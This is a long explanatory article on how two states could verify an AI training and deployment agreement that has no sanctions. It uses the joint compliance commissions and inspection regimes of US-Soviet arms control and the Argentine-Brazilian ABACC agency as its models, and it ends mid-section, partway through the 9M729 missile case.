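# Verifying AI Training and Deployment under Bilateral Agreements without Sanctions

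## What a bilateral AI agreement without sanctions is

In a bilateral AI agreement, two states accept limits on how they and the companies on their territory build or use artificial intelligence. In the form without sanctions, the states leave supervision to a joint commission of representatives from both. The commission receives each side's reports, discusses doubts and arranges inspections, and it normally acts only when both sides agree. The agreement gives neither the commission nor anyone else the power to fine a state, cut off its trade or punish it in any other way.

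The pattern comes from nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance without a third party, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND that has not yet been formally peer reviewed. The paper also cites studies that found standing consultative commissions helpful for clearing up doubts.

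As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known bilateral AI agreement with verification. Verification here means a procedure for gathering evidence on whether each side keeps the rules and assessing that evidence. The United States and China do have a dialogue for exchanging views and plans for a channel to report AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because President Trump dislikes the word AI and prefers "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 has since required federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI in official correspondence, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*.

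### Finding, judging and responding

People discussing treaties often use "enforcement" to cover three separate jobs: finding evidence, judging what it means, and acting on that judgement. Suppose a satellite photographs a large new building with its own electrical substation. The photograph is evidence. Someone must then judge whether the building holds AI chips, whether its owner should have reported it, and whether the omission was a breach or a clerical error. The response is what the other state does after that.

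Nuclear non-proliferation assigns verification and enforcement to different organisations. As Baker and colleagues point out, the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance and refers cases of apparent non-compliance to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. Researchers on AI verification make the same distinction. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes its tools as detecting violations but not enforcing compliance on their own. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the American and Chinese governments could each verify that the other keeps a bilateral agreement, and they do not cover enforcement.

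An agreement without sanctions still includes finding possible violations and judging whether they are breaches. It lacks only a joint response. The judging is somewhat weaker, however, because a commission that acts by agreement cannot declare a state in breach over that state's objection. Each government therefore decides for itself whether the other has broken the agreement, and it can use the commission to hear the other's explanation first.

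### Sanctions and self-help

The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that codifies international law, calls the term "sanction" imprecise in its draft commentary on state responsibility. People often use it for action that a group of states takes or that an international organisation mandates. For a bilateral agreement, it is more useful to define a sanction narrowly, as a penalty that the agreement or its commission can impose on a violator. Without such penalties, an injured state still has self-help, meaning any action it may take on its own.

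The simplest form of self-help is to stop keeping the agreement. A state can suspend or end a treaty under article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties if the other party materially breaches it, or it can withdraw if the treaty has an exit clause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that signatories will probably want such a clause, because a state's view of AI's risks and benefits is likely to change faster than its views in other fields. It also argues that a state that feels too tightly bound is more likely to cheat.

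A state may also take unfriendly measures that break no obligation, which lawyers call retorsion. Examples include embargoes, reduced diplomatic contact and ending voluntary aid. Refusing to sell AI chips would also qualify, provided no trade agreement requires the sale.

Countermeasures go further, because the injured state temporarily withholds something it owes the violator. Under the International Law Commission's conditions, the injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. The measure must be non-forcible, proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and its purpose must be to induce compliance, not to punish. A state that takes countermeasures based on its own reading of the facts may itself be in breach if the other side turns out to have complied.

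Responding in kind to a violation is hard to reverse in AI. If one state trains an oversized model because the other did, that model still exists after both return to the rules, and at best its owner locks it away. Being free to exceed a limit is also of little use to a state that lacks the chips to reach it. The International Law Commission does not require a response in kind, partly because the injured state may be unable to give one, so such a state could withhold something else.

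Evidence is therefore useful even where no court or council will ever act on it. A state that suspends its duties on a hunch risks becoming the violator itself, but with good evidence of a breach it can defend the decision.

### Covert violation and open refusal

A state can break an agreement by covert violation or by refusal. In a covert violation, it hides the breach while appearing to cooperate. For example, it might file its reports, attend meetings and admit inspectors to its declared sites while training a forbidden model at an undeclared one. In a refusal, it openly declines to provide a report, attend a meeting or allow an inspection that the agreement requires.

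Covert violations are hard to detect. A refusal to admit inspectors is obvious to everyone but hard to judge, because the refusing state may be hiding a forbidden model or protecting military or commercial secrets unrelated to the rules. AI companies hold plenty of material they would not want a rival's inspectors to see.

Baker and colleagues mention two ways to deal with this in advance. The parties can define a refusal as a breach of procedure in its own right, or they can presume that it indicates a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Neither brings a penalty where there are no sanctions. Still, if the text makes refusal a breach, the other state has a wrongful act to respond to and need not first prove what lies behind the closed door. (Its response would have to be proportionate to the refusal, which may be a good deal less than it would like.)

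### Chips, compute and models

Rules on AI need something inspectors can count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of where verification fails, observes that proposals for international AI agreements rely largely on controlling hardware.

The basic hardware unit is the AI chip, a processor that efficiently runs the calculations of AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. A server typically holds four to eight such chips, a rack holds many servers, and a cluster links racks together. An AI data center is a building that houses one or more clusters.

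Compute is the amount of calculation that a job uses, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. FLOP is a total quantity and is easily confused with FLOP per second, a rate, because the abbreviations look alike. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts a state-of-the-art rack at about half an exaFLOP per second ($5 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second), using 120 kilowatts of power.

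Training is the computation that produces or changes a model. The result is a set of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A large model has billions of them. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them like any other file, so inspectors cannot count models the way they count missiles. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. Deployment is putting the model to use, whether for the public or inside the developer's own organisation.

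Training and inference are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) splits developers' compute into pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Baker and colleagues write that developers may increasingly train models on text generated by other models. Generating that text is technically inference, but it is done for training.

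### A training cap and a testing duty

Such an agreement might contain two rules. The first, a training cap, forbids each state and the companies on its territory to train any model with more than $10^{27}$ FLOP. This figure is a placeholder. For comparison, the largest training runs probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 (*International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*).

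At the rate above, one rack running constantly would need $10^{27} / (5 \times 10^{17}) = 2 \times 10^9$ seconds, or about 63 years, to reach the cap. A thousand racks would need 23 days, and a one-gigawatt site with 8,000 racks would need about three. Real training runs take longer because they never keep every chip at its peak rate, but even these rough figures show why a compute cap is appealing. Breaking it quickly takes a very large number of chips, which are hard to hide.

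The cap is still a crude rule, because the size of a training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk. Better algorithms also let developers get more capability from the same compute, so a fixed cap restrains them less each year. Scher and Thiergart use a similar threshold as an example, but they say they chose their examples to illustrate verification methods, not because these were the most desirable goals. Their threshold covers pre-training, the long first stage of training, and they acknowledge that states may later need to look at post-training or inference as well.

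The other rule requires a developer, before deploying a model widely, to test it for agreed dangers, such as how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the results point to an unmanageable risk, the developer must address it and show through further tests that it has done so before deploying the model. The US-China talks have not reached this point. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, which would not require anyone to test.

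"Wide" deployment needs a definition that does not depend on whether the public can see the model. A disinformation operation, a campaign of cyber attacks or a developer's own research could each use a model on a huge scale without offering it for sale. Baker and colleagues instead measure scale by hardware use, counting deployment as large once it keeps thousands of top-end chips busy for several months. Danger is harder to measure. The science of testing models is young, as Scher and Thiergart concede, and a state could fully comply with a testing requirement using tests that miss the danger everyone is worried about.

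### Four questions for the verifier

Verification starts from declarations, each state's own reports of the large clusters on its territory and what their owners ran on them. Baker and colleagues divide the task of checking these into four questions:

1. Were the declared models and outputs produced as claimed? A state might report a training run of $8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP that really took three times as much.
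2. Do they have the required properties? A declaration can be perfectly honest and still describe a breach. A state might list a widely deployed model and hope that nobody notices the missing tests.
3. Is all use of the known data centers accounted for? A site can appear in the declaration while some of its chips work on a run that does not.
4. Are there hidden data centers or chip collections? These include chips scattered over many small sites that one owner operates together.

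If everything declared is true and lawful, and nothing large is undeclared, then all large-scale use of AI compute complies with the rules. The evidence for these conditions is never conclusive, so a government has to settle for a level of confidence, perhaps 90%. Small breaches can also add up. A state might run $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP of a training job on unreported time at a known site and another $6 \times 10^{26}$ at a hidden one, exceeding the cap only when the two are combined. Baker and colleagues suggest a margin for this, such as setting the threshold for each check at half that of the overall rule.

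A violator needs to get past only one of the checks, and will pick the weakest. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the chances that each check exposes a violation aimed at it, the chance that the whole system catches a calculating violator is roughly

$$P = \min(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4).$$

Say that three of the checks work nine times in ten and the search for hidden sites works three times in ten. The violator builds a hidden site, and the system catches it three times in ten. Money spent on improving the other checks changes nothing. (The formula ignores cost: a hidden data center might be so expensive that a violator prefers a riskier but cheaper route.)

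Some rules would not need all four checks. If the agreement only limited how many chips each state may own, inspectors could compare the declared total with the limit and search for hidden chips, without examining what any chip does. The training cap requires more, because the same chip can do permitted and forbidden work, but inspectors need not examine the details of a computation if they can show in another way that it was not training. A developer can prove that it tested one model by producing the results, but the testing duty also implies that no untested model is in wide use anywhere in the country, and inspectors need all four checks to establish that.

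Finding hidden chips will probably be the weakest part of verification once violations get small. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that this is the first task to become intractable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because current methods can find a large data center but may not find a facility the size of a rack. Baker and colleagues avoid that range by covering only activity that takes thousands of chips. They calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards match the computing power of 33 H100s, so inspectors policing tens of chips would have to worry about gaming hardware. With the higher threshold, a dangerous model running on a modest number of chips may escape the rules. They expect this problem to grow as better chips and more efficient algorithms make violations easier, and they think verification is unlikely to keep any fixed level of AI capability out of reach indefinitely.

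## How joint commissions work, from declaration to decision

Washington and Moscow set up four joint commissions for particular arms agreements during and after the Cold War. The Standing Consultative Commission served the SALT I agreements of 1972, which included the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Special Verification Commission served the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission served START (1991), and the Bilateral Consultative Commission served New START (2010). Both of these treaties limited long-range nuclear forces. The official names are easy to confuse, so it is easier to call them the ABM, INF, START and New START commissions.

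None of the four commissions could punish anyone, a point that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, makes explicitly about the ABM commission. The commissions differed in how much their treaties had settled before the delegates first met. The ABM Treaty left most doubts for the delegates to discuss. New START fixed the reports, deadlines and inspection rights in advance, so its commission dealt mainly with questions the treaty had not settled.

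Suppose that in 2015 an American analyst counts ten mobile missile launchers in a satellite photograph of a Russian base, but Russia has declared only nine.

### Declarations and notifications

The analyst can compare the photograph with a declared number because New START obliged each side to give the other a database of its missiles, launchers and heavy bombers, listed base by base. The two governments exchanged fresh data every six months. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number, which inspectors could read off the equipment and look up. Each side could use the database to see how the other arrived at its totals under the treaty. The limits were 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 long-range missiles and bombers, according to Exchange Monitor, a trade news service.

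Mobile launchers could move during the six months between data exchanges, so the two governments also notified each other of changes. When a missile or launcher changed base or left service, its owner usually had five days to report it. Some notices were due in advance. The owner of a new solid-fuelled missile had to announce its departure from the factory at least 48 hours beforehand, which gave the other side time to observe it by satellite. Both governments sent these messages through permanently staffed centers in the two capitals. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000, according to the US State Department, or nearly six a day over twelve years.

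The analyst should therefore wait at first, because if the tenth launcher arrived on Monday, Russia may still be within its five days to report it. An AI agreement would need a similar deadline for reporting chips that reach a data center between declarations. Otherwise, an ordinary delivery could look like a violation for months.

### Looking from above

Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union each used its own "national technical means", mostly satellites and other remote sensors, to verify the other's compliance. Neither needed permission to photograph the other from space, and each promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification. The article also banned deliberate concealment but didn't require either side to change its existing construction or assembly practices, so a factory that had always assembled its missiles under a roof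 could continue to do so.

The INF Treaty went further for its first three years. The Soviet Union had road-mobile missiles whose range was too long for the treaty to cover, and American analysts wanted to be sure that no banned missiles were among them. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask to see the missiles at a base. Soviet crews then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and move the missiles and launchers outside, where they had to stay in view for up to six hours.

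Even with the roof off, a satellite can count missiles but not the warheads under their nose cones.

### Asking for an explanation

Suppose five days pass and no notification arrives. The American government now has a question, and all four commissions provided a forum for raising it.

The ABM commission had to hold at least two sessions a year under its founding memorandum (1972), and more if either commissioner asked. Its regulations, which the commissioners adopted in a protocol of 30 May 1973, let them write or speak to each other between sessions. They were supposed to give advance notice of topics "when possible", but either could raise any matter within the commission's remit during a session.

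Article XIII of the INF Treaty, quoted in Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016), required the parties to meet ("shall meet") to resolve questions about compliance if either requested it. Under the START rules, the side requesting a session had to list its questions, name its head of delegation and propose a date, and the session had to start within 30 days of that date. START also provided for special sessions on urgent compliance concerns.

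Governments do not always use these rights. Tabirian (2016) reported in *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week* that the INF commission held its 30th session in November 2016. It had not met since 2003, even though the United States had been publicly accusing Russia of testing a banned missile for two years before the 2016 session.

A treaty can also require the parties to attend meetings without requiring them to answer questions. Under the ABM Treaty, each side gave the other information "on a voluntary basis", so if the extra launcher had fallen under that treaty, the Soviet commissioner could have called it a training dummy and offered no proof.

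### Sending inspectors

Under New START, Washington had a better option that did not involve the commission. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory and chose where to make them.

Up to ten of these were Type One inspections, at bases for intercontinental missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers. Inspectors there checked the declared numbers of weapons and could count the warheads on a missile. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage depots and test ranges that held only non-deployed equipment. Teams also used Type Two inspections to confirm that the other side had converted or destroyed weapons as reported.

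In the invented case, the United States would announce a Type One inspection at least 32 hours before its team landed in Russia, and the team would name the base only after arriving. Russia would then have to stop moving the relevant equipment in and out of that base. The inspectors could count the launchers and compare their count with the database. If they also wanted to check warheads, the base's officers would tell them how many each missile carried, and the inspectors would pick one missile for the Russians to open. The Russians could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

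Opening one missile per visit sounds feeble, but samples add up. If a fraction $f$ of the missiles carry undeclared extra warheads and the inspectors open $n$ missiles at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

If one missile in ten is in breach, a year's ten inspections have a 65% chance of finding at least one violation. If one in fifty is, the chance is only 18%, rising to 64% after five years. These figures assume that every Type One inspection goes to a missile base and that the cheater cannot remove the evidence before inspectors arrive. A quota like New START's is therefore good at catching widespread cheating but may take years to catch an isolated case. That is tolerable for warheads, because a few extra hardly change the balance. It would be less tolerable for AI, where one forbidden training run could be the whole violation.

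Both countries used their inspection rights almost in full. The State Department counted 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and the quota of 36 a year would allow 324 over nine years. But the quota covered only sites that one side had declared, at the time or earlier, so neither country could use an inspection to check a warehouse that had never appeared in the database.

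START had roughly a dozen kinds of inspection. A side with an urgent concern could propose a special visit to an undeclared site, but the other side could refuse and suggest another way to settle the matter.

The INF Treaty was the first of these agreements with on-site inspections. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, until inspections ended in 2001. That makes at most 185 for each side. Joerg Menzel's summary of the treaty describes how inspectors also watched the perimeter of one missile plant in each country around the clock for thirteen years. At the Soviet plant in Votkinsk, the Americans agreed not to inspect any shipment smaller than the launch canister of an SS-20, the main Soviet missile that the treaty banned. Anything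 smaller could not have held the missile, so the limit gave the plant some privacy without letting an SS-20 leave uninspected.

These inspections had to begin before the full rules were agreed. In 1988 the INF commission agreed to apply draft procedures provisionally, and the two sides carried out more than 200 inspections while their diplomats were still negotiating how the commission should run. The full agreement on inspections, which had six annexes, followed in December 1989 and covered details such as what equipment inspectors could bring and who would house and feed them.

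### In the closed session

Inspectors cannot settle everything on site. Under the INF rules, a team that thought an ambiguity remained could ask its hosts to photograph the object. The photograph then gave the diplomats specific evidence to discuss. For example, the tenth launcher might turn out to be a wooden decoy or an old vehicle with its missile equipment half removed, and the two governments might disagree about whether it counts.

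At this point the matter belongs to the commission. In the ABM commission, which was typical, a commissioner and a deputy led each delegation, with whatever staff and experts they wanted. The two commissioners took turns in the chair and could hand technical matters to a working group. The members represented their governments rather than acting as independent judges. A secret White House directive, *Special Verification Commission* (1989), told the American delegation to the INF commission to carry out the president's instructions under the general direction of the National Security Council. A separate committee in Washington continued to analyse Soviet compliance. The delegates could report what the other side had told them and argue over it, but their governments decided whether to believe it.

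The ABM commission met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners consented. Privacy made it easier for one delegation to hint at what its satellites had seen, and for the other to correct a mistake without publicly backing down. But outsiders learned very little, and a legislature or the public might reasonably want to know more. After a ten-day session of the New START commission in 2018, Exchange Monitor could quote only a State Department announcement that the delegations had continued to discuss "practical issues related to the implementation of the Treaty".

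### Agreement or deadlock

A dispute ends most simply when the accused side explains the activity or stops it. According to the American account published with the text of the ABM Treaty, every Soviet activity that the United States had questioned in the commission either ceased or turned out, after further information, to be no cause for concern. This is one government's description of its own complaints, and it omits how long some took to resolve; the dispute over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk lasted for years.

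Sometimes a commission has to decide what a rule means even though the facts are clear. The ABM Treaty forbade either side to test ordinary radars "in an ABM mode", but it was unclear whether a side broke this rule if a ballistic missile happened to cross the field of view of a radar built for another purpose. The commission issued an agreed statement that such a radar did not count as tested in an ABM mode if it was doing its normal job, was not working with an ABM radar and was not doing anything that only an ABM radar does. The two sides would bring later doubts about individual radars back to the commission and resolve them "on a mutually acceptable basis".

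A commission can also fix a treaty's procedures. The New START commission could change the treaty's protocol, which held the detailed rules, as long as the changes didn't affect either side's substantive rights or obligations, according to *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation. Much of this work was routine. In February 2012, the commission agreed in its *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) that each country would hand over telemetry, the data that a missile radios back in flight, from one of its 2011 launches. In another agreement signed the same day, the two sides agreed to bring questions left open after an equipment demonstration back to the commission.

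The commissions could also adapt a treaty to larger upheavals. When the Soviet Union broke up, its INF obligations passed to several new states. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Implementation Agreements*, the INF commission produced seven agreements at its 21st session, largely to make the treaty work with more members. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all signed them.

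If the two sides could not agree, the procedure ended without a decision. The commissions had no neutral chair, and their treaties named no arbitrator. Washington could raise the tenth launcher again at the next session or use another inspection on the same base. It could also publish its own evidence or, as a last resort, withdraw from the treaty. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that had put the departing country's supreme interests at risk. The parties could use those months for a final attempt at a settlement.

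### What consensus gives and costs

The main differences between the four bodies are these:

| | ABM commission | INF commission | START commission | New START commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may call a meeting** | Either commissioner, on top of two sessions a year | Either party | Either party, with special sessions for urgent concerns | Either party, on top of two sessions a year unless both agree otherwise |
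| **How it decides** | Both sides agree | Both sides agree | Both sides agree; after 1991, at least the United States and one other party | Both sides agree |
| **What is confidential** | All proceedings, unless both consent to publish | Discussions; signed results are open unless both agree to keep them secret | Discussions; signed results are normally open | Discussions; signed results are normally open |
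| **Inspections under the treaty** | None | Short-notice visits and constant monitoring of one plant on each side, until 2001 | About a dozen kinds, plus monitoring of missile plants | Up to 18 a year: ten Type One and eight Type Two |
| **What it may not do** | Penalise a party or demand information | Penalise a party or find a breach over its objection | Penalise a party or force a special visit | Penalise a party or alter its substantive rights and duties |

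All four bodies worked by consensus, so neither side could outvote the other and impose a new obligation on it. This is probably a large part of why two governments that deeply distrusted each other agreed to have commissions at all.

The START commission kept its two-sided structure after the Soviet Union dissolved, when the United States faced four partners, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which might have formed a permanent majority. The amended rules allowed as few as two parties to sign an agreement, but one of them had to be the United States. The United States could call a special session about any of the four, and they could call one about the United States, but the rules had no provision for one of the four to call a session about another.

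The drawback is that the accused government can block a finding. The commission could not record that Russia's explanation was unsatisfactory unless Russia agreed, no matter how good the photograph of the tenth launcher was. A government can also stall by repeatedly asking for more technical detail, which would be hard to distinguish from genuine confusion.

A commission with two members can act only when both agree, so majority voting would not prevent deadlock. The parties could appoint an outside umpire, but nuclear powers have been unwilling to do so. They could instead write rules in advance that apply whether or not the commission agrees. New START's inspection quota was one such rule. Russia accepted the whole quota when it ratified the treaty, so the United States did not need the commission's approval for each visit. The same approach would suit an AI agreement. If the text states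 how many data centers each side may visit every year and what the inspectors may examine there, a deadlock in the commission does less damage.

Such rights still depend on the host letting inspectors in. New START entered into force in February 2011, and the parties extended it for five years in 2021 (Congressional Research Service, 2022, *The New START Treaty*). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, three years before the extension ran out.

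### A shared inspectorate

Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, chose a different arrangement. In July 1991 they signed an agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. The agreement created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

ABACC is a standing organisation with its own secretariat, whereas the American and Soviet commissioners met only periodically. It keeps accounts of the nuclear material in both countries and checks them by sending Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The inspectors come from the two countries' nuclear institutions but work for ABACC during a mission. Each country therefore has people who know the other's plants well, and because each inspects the other, neither has much reason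 to make the visits unpleasant.

The main practical difference between ABACC and the Soviet-American arrangement is who makes the first assessment. ABACC's secretariat evaluates the inspection results and must immediately report any discrepancy in a country's records to a commission of four, two from each side. The commission informs the country concerned, which must correct the problem. The shared secretariat works from accounts that both countries have already accepted, whereas a Soviet or American complaint began as one government's accusation against the other, based on evidence the accuser might not want to show. But ABACC's commission is evenly split, so the two members from an accused country can still refuse to agree, as either side could in the Soviet-American case.

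ABACC has no sanctions either. If one country seriously breaches the founding agreement, Article XIX allows the other to end the agreement or suspend all or part of it, and to notify the secretaries-general of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The injured country would have much the same right to end or suspend the agreement under general treaty law, but the article adds a formal way to inform the rest of the world.

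Argentina and Brazil have never had to rely on ABACC alone, however, because the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects in both countries, under an agreement with them and ABACC that took effect in 1994. The agency reaches its own conclusions and can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. ABACC is therefore good evidence that former rivals can inspect each other for decades, but weaker evidence that they would have trusted the results without a second inspectorate.

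## How joint commissions have handled covert violations

Most of what outsiders know about the ABM commission's early disputes comes from one secret hearing. In September 1979 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned the serving American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal. Six weeks later it published most of the transcript as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), which also reprints a State Department report on the complaints each side had made since 1972, eight American and six Soviet. This is the American version of events, and the administration had a reason to make the commission look good because it wanted the Senate to approve a new treaty, SALT II.

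### Late launchers and a suspicious radar

Besides the ABM Treaty, SALT I included the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Soviet Union could have more than 740 launchers on submarines only if it scrapped older ones. The ABM commission drafted procedures that gave the Soviets four months to dismantle the old launchers after a new submarine left port for sea trials.

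By early 1976 the Soviets should have dismantled 51 launchers, but 41 were behind schedule. American analysts had noticed the delay and Washington had decided to complain, but the Soviet delegation admitted it first. The delegation promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand to send no more submarines with replacement launchers on sea trials until then. The State Department later reported that the Soviets had kept both promises.

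The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* reports that analysts counted at least 39 of the 67 launchers due by early October 1976 as fully dismantled. At the sites of another 20, the work was essentially finished, but the Soviets had not removed all the equipment they should have. Graybeal told the senators that the delay was the only clear Soviet violation he knew of. He thought the Soviets had broken the commission's procedures but had never had more usable launchers than the agreement allowed.

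Soviet reports were sometimes more accurate than American intelligence. In 1975, American analysts predicted that the Soviets would report six submarine launchers above the 740 mark. The Soviets reported 23, and when the analysts checked, they found that the Soviet figure was right.

Graybeal considered a dispute over a Soviet radar potentially the most damaging. In 1973 and 1974 the United States observed what looked like a radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The treaty banned testing ordinary radars "in an ABM mode" to stop a country from turning its air defences into a nationwide missile defence. But the activity could also have been innocent, because a test range needs instruments to track its own missiles. When the United States raised the matter, the Soviets denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and pointed out that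 the treaty did not limit range instruments. The activity stopped soon afterwards.

The State Department's account does not establish what the radar had been doing. If the tests were the first step towards an illegal defence, a question asked in private stopped the work while it was still easy to abandon. If they were range measurements, the Soviets gave up a lawful activity to end a dispute.

### False alarms and loopholes

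In 1973 American analysts spotted silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet launch sites. If these had been new missile launchers, they would have violated the Interim Agreement. The Soviets said the silos were hardened control posts. The United States eventually agreed, but it did not close the matter until early 1977, and this false alarm took longer to clear up than the radar tests took to end.

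Governments also filter out some false alarms before they reach a commission. In 1975 the United States investigated whether the Soviets had been blinding its satellites with something like a laser. The cause turned out to be large fires along broken gas pipelines, and the United States never raised the matter with the Soviets.

During the SALT I talks, the United States wanted to restrict "heavy" missiles, but the Soviets refused to agree on a definition, so the American delegation issued its own. The Soviets then deployed the SS-19 missile, which was heavy by the American definition but broke no agreed rule. The two sides discussed it in the commission before leaving it to the SALT II negotiators, who wrote weight limits that both accepted. A cap on AI training would be open to the same dispute if only one government had said whether post-training counts.

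The Soviets had complaints too. From 1973 American crews covered Minuteman missile silos with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet while working on them. The Soviets complained that the shelters blocked the view from space, and the Americans replied that they kept the weather out. In 1977 the United States decided to cut the shelters' size by almost half, which did not satisfy Moscow, and in May 1979 it stopped using them. Graybeal thought the complaint about the shelters was the only legitimate one the Soviets had made. The Soviets dropped another, about the dismantling of an American missile-defence radar in Montana, after the Americans showed them before-and-after photographs.

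*A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) reports that most of the early American questions fell into grey areas of the treaty, and that the two sides dealt with them by writing agreed statements. This work was useful but slow to start. The United States brought no compliance complaint to the commission until a special session in early 1975, although some of its concerns dated from 1973. Analysts needed time to measure the SS-19, officials argued over how to approach the issue, and nobody wanted to reveal an intelligence source or make a mistaken charge. Similar caution could easily delay a complaint about a forbidden AI training run until after the run had finished.

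### The Krasnoyarsk radar

A nationwide missile defence needs large radars that can track many warheads at once, and these take years to build. The ABM Treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. An agreed statement made an exception for large radars that tracked objects in space or helped with verification.

In July 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was 500 miles inland and pointed across Soviet territory, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that it violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviets replied that it would track spacecraft, which would have made it legal. A classified American study, described in The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious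 ABM Violation*, concluded that the radar could not do that job. The Soviets had therefore concealed the radar's purpose rather than its existence.

The commission made no headway, but it was weaker than usual at the time. The Reagan administration heavily downplayed it between 1981 and 1985, and Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that airing accusations of Soviet cheating in the press further limited the commission's ability to discuss them. The Soviet Union had its own objections to American radars, including one in Britain.

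At least one Soviet official knew that the Americans were right. In a note of 24 December 1986, made available by George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. He added that the Americans disputed the "numerous explanations" that it was for space tracking. Another Soviet paper, also from George Washington University, suggested that, as a last resort, Moscow offer to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries gave up their right to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. This condition makes sense because the United States had been pursuing the Strategic Defense Initiative since 1983, a missile-defence programme that the treaty could obstruct.

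The dispute over the Soviet radar peaked in August 1988, when the two governments met in Geneva for the ABM Treaty's regular five-year review. In a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988), the United States complained that it had pressed the matter for more than five years in the commission and elsewhere, and said that only dismantling the radar would correct the violation. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the meeting ended without agreement. The United States declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" while the radar stood and threatened to call the radar a material breach.

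Moscow looked for a way to keep the radar. During the review, a Soviet negotiator informally suggested running it jointly with the Americans to track objects in deep space, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. He also said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it. The Soviets later transferred the site to their Academy, and an ambassador told the Los Angeles Times, in *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, that the dispute had become a matter of "face". The United States rejected these compromises. The radar's location and orientation violated the treaty, and changing who ran it would not correct the violation.

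In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to US Secretary of State James Baker that the radar was for early warning, not space tracking, and said that the Soviets had chosen the site for convenience and to save money (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). A month later he told the Soviet parliament that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He also implied that the military had misled the civilian leaders (Los Angeles Times, 1989). It may have done so, but Katayev had written his note almost three years earlier.

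According to Hafemeister, a presidential report of March 1993 called the radar a clear-cut violation with no military significance for shooting down American missiles. The radar still cast doubt on Soviet compliance for six years.

The Soviet radar violation at Krasnoyarsk ended mostly because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty cutting long-range nuclear forces, which he could not have while the radar stood. The United States imposed no sanction and stayed in the ABM Treaty, but it withheld the new agreement. This worked because the Soviets wanted that agreement and because their leadership had changed since the violation began.

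### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty let a country test a missile to the banned ranges from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. The American intelligence chief, Dan Coats, accused Russia of using this exception as cover for the 9M729, a cruise missile. In his account, which The Diplomat (2018) printed, Russia first tested the missile to long range from a fixed launcher. It then tested the same missile from a road-mobile launcher to less than 500 km, the lower limit of the ban. Each test looked lawful if analysts considered it alone. They could see the violation only if they knew that both launchers had fired the same missile. (A training run split between two sites would pose the same problem.)

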